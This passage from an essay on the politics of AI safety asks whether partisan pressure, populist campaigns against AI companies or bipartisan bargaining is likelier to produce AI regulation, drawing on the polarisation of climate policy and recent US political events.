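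Skytte (2025) found in *The Effect of Real-news Party Cues* that party cues in real news stories barely changed most people's policy views. This is evidence against a large immediate backlash, but not against a slow one. If cues made Republicans half a point more sceptical each year, a typical experiment would miss the effect, but the change would add up to ten points over twenty years.

### Which parts of the comparison hold for AI?

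| | Climate change | AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Early opinion** | Similar concern in both parties | Majorities of both parties worried, with signs of a growing gap |
| **Proposed remedies** | Taxes, regulation, treaties | Regulation, liability, treaties |
| **Who would lose money** | Fossil fuel companies and their workers, many in Republican areas | AI companies and their investors, who give to both parties |
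| **What the parties dispute** | Whether people are causing it, how urgent it is and what to do | Mostly how fast to go and what to do |
| **Industry's public position** | Years of casting doubt on the science | Several company leaders have asked for a slower pace |

The best reason to take the warning seriously is that the remedies for AI risk sound partisan. As the asteroid essay notes, "regulate tech companies" sounds left-wing and "beat China" sounds right-wing. Republicans who dislike regulation had a reason to doubt climate science, because accepting it seemed to commit them to regulation. They could come to doubt AI risk for the same reason.

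The parallel with climate politics is weaker for economic interests. A Republican in a coal town could lose a job to climate policy, but few Republican voters work for AI companies, and many oppose data centers.

The Republican party also contains a faction with its own reasons to restrain AI. According to The American Conservative, many of the right's AI sceptics draw on Christian social thought and welcomed the pope's recent encyclical on technology. They also remember how globalisation emptied factory towns. These reasons did not come from Democrats, so a Democratic endorsement is less likely to discredit them. But most elected Republicans usually side with the technology investors.

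The parties' early agreement about AI's dangers offers little protection by itself, since they were once close on climate change too.

### The case for partisan pressure

*AI safety has been getting polarization wrong*, posted on 30 November to LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, argues that fears of a backlash are mistaken (garrison, 2026). When a leader's policy is unpopular, partisan criticism draws attention to it, which hurts the leader, helps the opposition and gives the leader a reason to retreat. Politicians who adopt a popular position improve their own image without damaging the position's. The post limits this claim to issues as popular and prominent as AI regulation has become.

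Its main examples are Trump's retreats on tariffs and on immigration enforcement in Minneapolis, both after intense partisan criticism. Trump was also under other pressure both times. He paused most of his new tariffs in April 2025 after share and bond prices fell sharply. In Minneapolis, federal agents had shot two people dead, and some Republicans had joined the criticism.

The tariff example may even count against the strategy, because investors would probably resist a slowdown in AI. AI-related shares fell in September after company leaders called for one. The post concedes that it will be "exceedingly difficult" to get Trump to do something he thinks will hurt the stock market.

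The post also points out that Republican attacks on President Biden's unpopular border policy did not make him want a looser one. In fact, he restricted asylum in June 2024. But the border dispute shows a danger in partisan pressure. In February 2024, most Republican senators blocked a border bill that one of their own colleagues had negotiated, after Trump urged them to reject it. A party that gains votes by complaining about a problem may prefer to leave it unsolved until the election, and Democrats could do the same with AI.

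The last example concerns Flock, a company whose cameras read number plates for the police. When Senator Bernie Sanders opposed the cameras, many right-wing users reposted him with comments such as "Bernie sucks, but this is based" ("based" is slang for admirable). This is good evidence that some conservatives can agree with a politician they dislike. The reposts don't show how many others came to like the cameras more because Sanders opposed them, since those people had less reason to repost him.

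Political pressure can fail even when a policy is popular, as it did with gun control. In 2013 about nine in ten Americans supported background checks for all gun buyers, yet a Senate bill to expand the checks got only 54 of the 60 votes it needed. Many of its opponents feared a backlash from gun owners who cared about the issue more than most supporters did. Pressure is more likely to work on AI because no comparable group of voters would punish a Republican for regulating it, though donors might.

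Both the LessWrong post and the asteroid essay favour recruiting Republicans. The post supports funding right-wing groups that worry about AI, and predicts that most of them would accept money from people who also fund the left. The post and the essay differ on whether loud support from Democrats would make that recruiting harder.

### The public against the companies

Populists want to replace the contest between left and right with one between the public and powerful companies. *I was Zohran's campaign manager* (themayadecline, 2026) sets out this strategy. Its author ran Zohran Mamdani's general election campaign for mayor of New York and now advises Guardrails Alliance, one of the AI-populist groups active in the midterms. The post argues that any rule strong enough to reduce the risk of extinction would also reduce AI companies' profits. It concludes that advocates shouldn't expect help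 from OpenAI or Anthropic when serious limits are under consideration, and should learn from the labour movement.

According to Gage, most factions start from the question "what is AI?", while AI populists start from "who has power?" The populists see surveillance, deepfakes and job losses both as real harms and as a way to recruit people to a larger campaign about wealth and power. One of their proposals is a "token tax", presumably a tax on the small units of text that models process, to get the companies to negotiate.

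The asteroid essay advises sticking to one cause and making as few enemies as possible. Populists want to do nearly the opposite and unite many causes against one enemy. Their approach can bring in people who care about their jobs or their children's schools and have never thought about extinction. It also gives voters who dislike AI companies but support Trump a reason to take part.

Populism can still repel people in both parties. Casting companies as villains may confirm business-friendly Republicans' suspicion that AI safety is an attack on markets. Some Democrats object too. Saunders's *The Political Cleavage Rotated and AI Has Bisected It* discusses a report by Dave Vorland of the Chamber of Progress, a centre-left group whose partners include technology companies. Vorland argues that attacking the industry cost Democrats votes. In a November 2025 poll, seven of the largest technology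 companies had an average net favourability of plus 34 points, while "Big Tech" scored minus 2.

That poll is a good reason to be wary of the slogan, but it is weak evidence of how voters see AI. People may like their phones and deliveries without trusting a laboratory that is trying to build superintelligence, and the poll came before the break-ins of 2026. Another poll in Saunders's article, from August 2024, is more useful to safety advocates. It found that 87% of voters wanted the Federal Trade Commission to work on data security, but fewer than 30% supported the agency's best-known lawsuits against technology mergers. A Democratic firm conducted it for a partisan client, so the exact figures may be unreliable. If the pattern is right, voters want protection from harm, which safety tests offer, more than they want smaller companies.

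Anger at companies can also turn into violence against individuals. *AI populism's warning shots* says some disillusioned young people may come to see AI executives as justified targets, as some saw the health insurance executive killed by a gunman in New York in 2024. But keeping quiet has risks too. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that safety advocates worked behind the scenes for so long that they left a vacuum, which lobbyists, populist politicians and "radicalized individuals" are now filling.

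### What can people agree on across party lines?

Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon both called for curbs on AI at a Washington conference in September 2026, but they disagreed about how to get them. *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon* (Shepard and Birnbaum, 2026) reported that Sanders wanted Congress to act, while Bannon preferred executive action by Trump because legislation would be "enormously complicated and take a while". *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (Javaid and Huo, 2026) described their policy proposals as "far apart".

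The disagreement between Sanders and Bannon matters because the next president could cancel an executive order on the first day in office. Saunders finds the same problem more widely among critics of the technology industry in both parties, who describe the villain in similar terms but propose different remedies. Lina Khan fought mergers as head of the Federal Trade Commission under Biden, while Senator Josh Hawley has concentrated on banning TikTok and changing the law that shields platforms from lawsuits over users' posts.

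Political opponents can postpone such arguments by signing a joint statement. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Bannon and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, both signed the statement. It left open who would enforce the ban and how to recognise a superintelligence.

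*Which side of the AI safety community are you in* defends this order of events by comparing it with the laws against child pornography, where legislators and experts worked out the definitions only after people broadly agreed that there should be a ban. The comparison is a reasonable answer to anyone who demands a finished bill before signing. But many Republicans fear that banning AI would let China get ahead, a concern that didn't arise with child pornography.

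The names on a joint statement may be more useful than its wording. If Merkley and Stecula are right about backlash, a Republican who would reject a proposal from Sanders alone should be less likely to reject it if Bannon also backs it. Researchers could test this by showing Republicans the same proposal with Sanders's name, with both names or with neither.

### Do leaders or voters move first?

How much party labels matter depends partly on how voters come to agree with their parties. Saunders contrasts two accounts of how American parties realigned after the 1960s. In *Issue Evolution* (1989), Edward Carmines and James Stimson argued that party leaders took positions on race and voters followed. Alan Abramowitz and Saunders argued in 1998 that voters played at least as large a part, moving to the party that already matched their views as the parties' positions became clearer.

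If voters follow their party leaders on AI safety, one hostile speech by a leader could do lasting damage, so advocates should try hard to prevent one. If voters instead divide according to their own outlooks, advocates' party labels matter less, and their best hope is to persuade people of every outlook that the danger is real.

Researchers would need to interview the same people repeatedly to tell these accounts apart. Suppose a Republican fears AI in 2026 and the party then turns against safety rules. By 2028 this voter may have stopped worrying, which would support the first account, or left the party, which would support the second. Few people are likely to change parties over AI while they care more about prices and immigration, so any widening of the party gap in the next few years would probably come mostly from people changing their minds about AI, which either leaders or events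 could cause.

### Does prominence help before positions harden?

Publicity puts pressure on politicians, but voters also learn from it which side their party is on. Guber found that people divided over the environment as they picked up cues from political elites, which suggests that more attention to AI safety could widen the partisan gap. The case for public pressure therefore depends on campaigners winning before that gap widens.

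Whether taking sides helps depends partly on the time frame, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose partisan pressure has a 30% chance of producing a strong AI law in the next two years, but if it fails, the opposing party hardens its opposition and the chance drops to 5% in each later two-year period. Suppose quiet bargaining has a 15% chance in each period. Partisan pressure is then more likely to have produced a law after two years (30% versus 15%), but bargaining is slightly more likely to have done so after six (39% versus 37%).

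| Chance of a law within | Partisan pressure | Quiet bargaining |
|---|---|---|
| **2 years** | 30% | 15% |
| **4 years** | 34% | 28% |
| **6 years** | 37% | 39% |
| **10 years** | 43% | 56% |

With these numbers, someone who expects dangerous AI within four years should choose pressure, and someone who expects it in ten should choose quiet bargaining. But if bargaining had only a 5% chance of working in each period, pressure would be the better choice no matter when dangerous AI was expected. The Senate talks that stalled in September are a reason to doubt that bargaining's chances are much higher than 5%, though three weeks of talks is a short test.

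Advocates can no longer keep AI out of public debate after the Hugging Face break-in and an election in which both parties argued about data centers. But AI may still not be prominent enough for the pressure strategy to work. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) note in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* that more voters cited corruption and the cost of living as major factors in their vote than cited AI and data centers.

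### Can one party legislate alone?

Because of the filibuster and Trump's veto, neither party can pass a federal AI law by itself in 2027 or 2028. According to both the LessWrong post and the asteroid essay, Republicans in power have to change their position. The post predicts that public pressure will bring this about, while the essay predicts that trust will.

Climate policy suggests that taking sides may eventually help. In 2009 more than one in six House Democrats voted against their party's main climate bill, which died in the Senate the next year. By 2022 the party was united enough to pass the Inflation Reduction Act, the largest American climate law, without any Republican votes. Polarisation had made Republican support nearly impossible to get, but had also made Democrats more willing to act alone.

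That route would work less well for AI safety. Democrats passed the climate law through budget reconciliation, a procedure that avoids the filibuster but is limited mainly to taxes and spending. A future Democratic government could probably use it for a token tax or to fund a testing agency, but probably not to require audits or ban a dangerous model.

A law passed by one party is also easier for the other to undo. In 2025 Republicans voted to end many of the 2022 law's clean-energy tax credits early, without any Democratic votes. Wind and solar power can survive some of these cuts because they are profitable in Republican states such as Texas and Iowa. Safety testing mostly costs companies money, so fewer businesses would lobby to keep a law that requires it.
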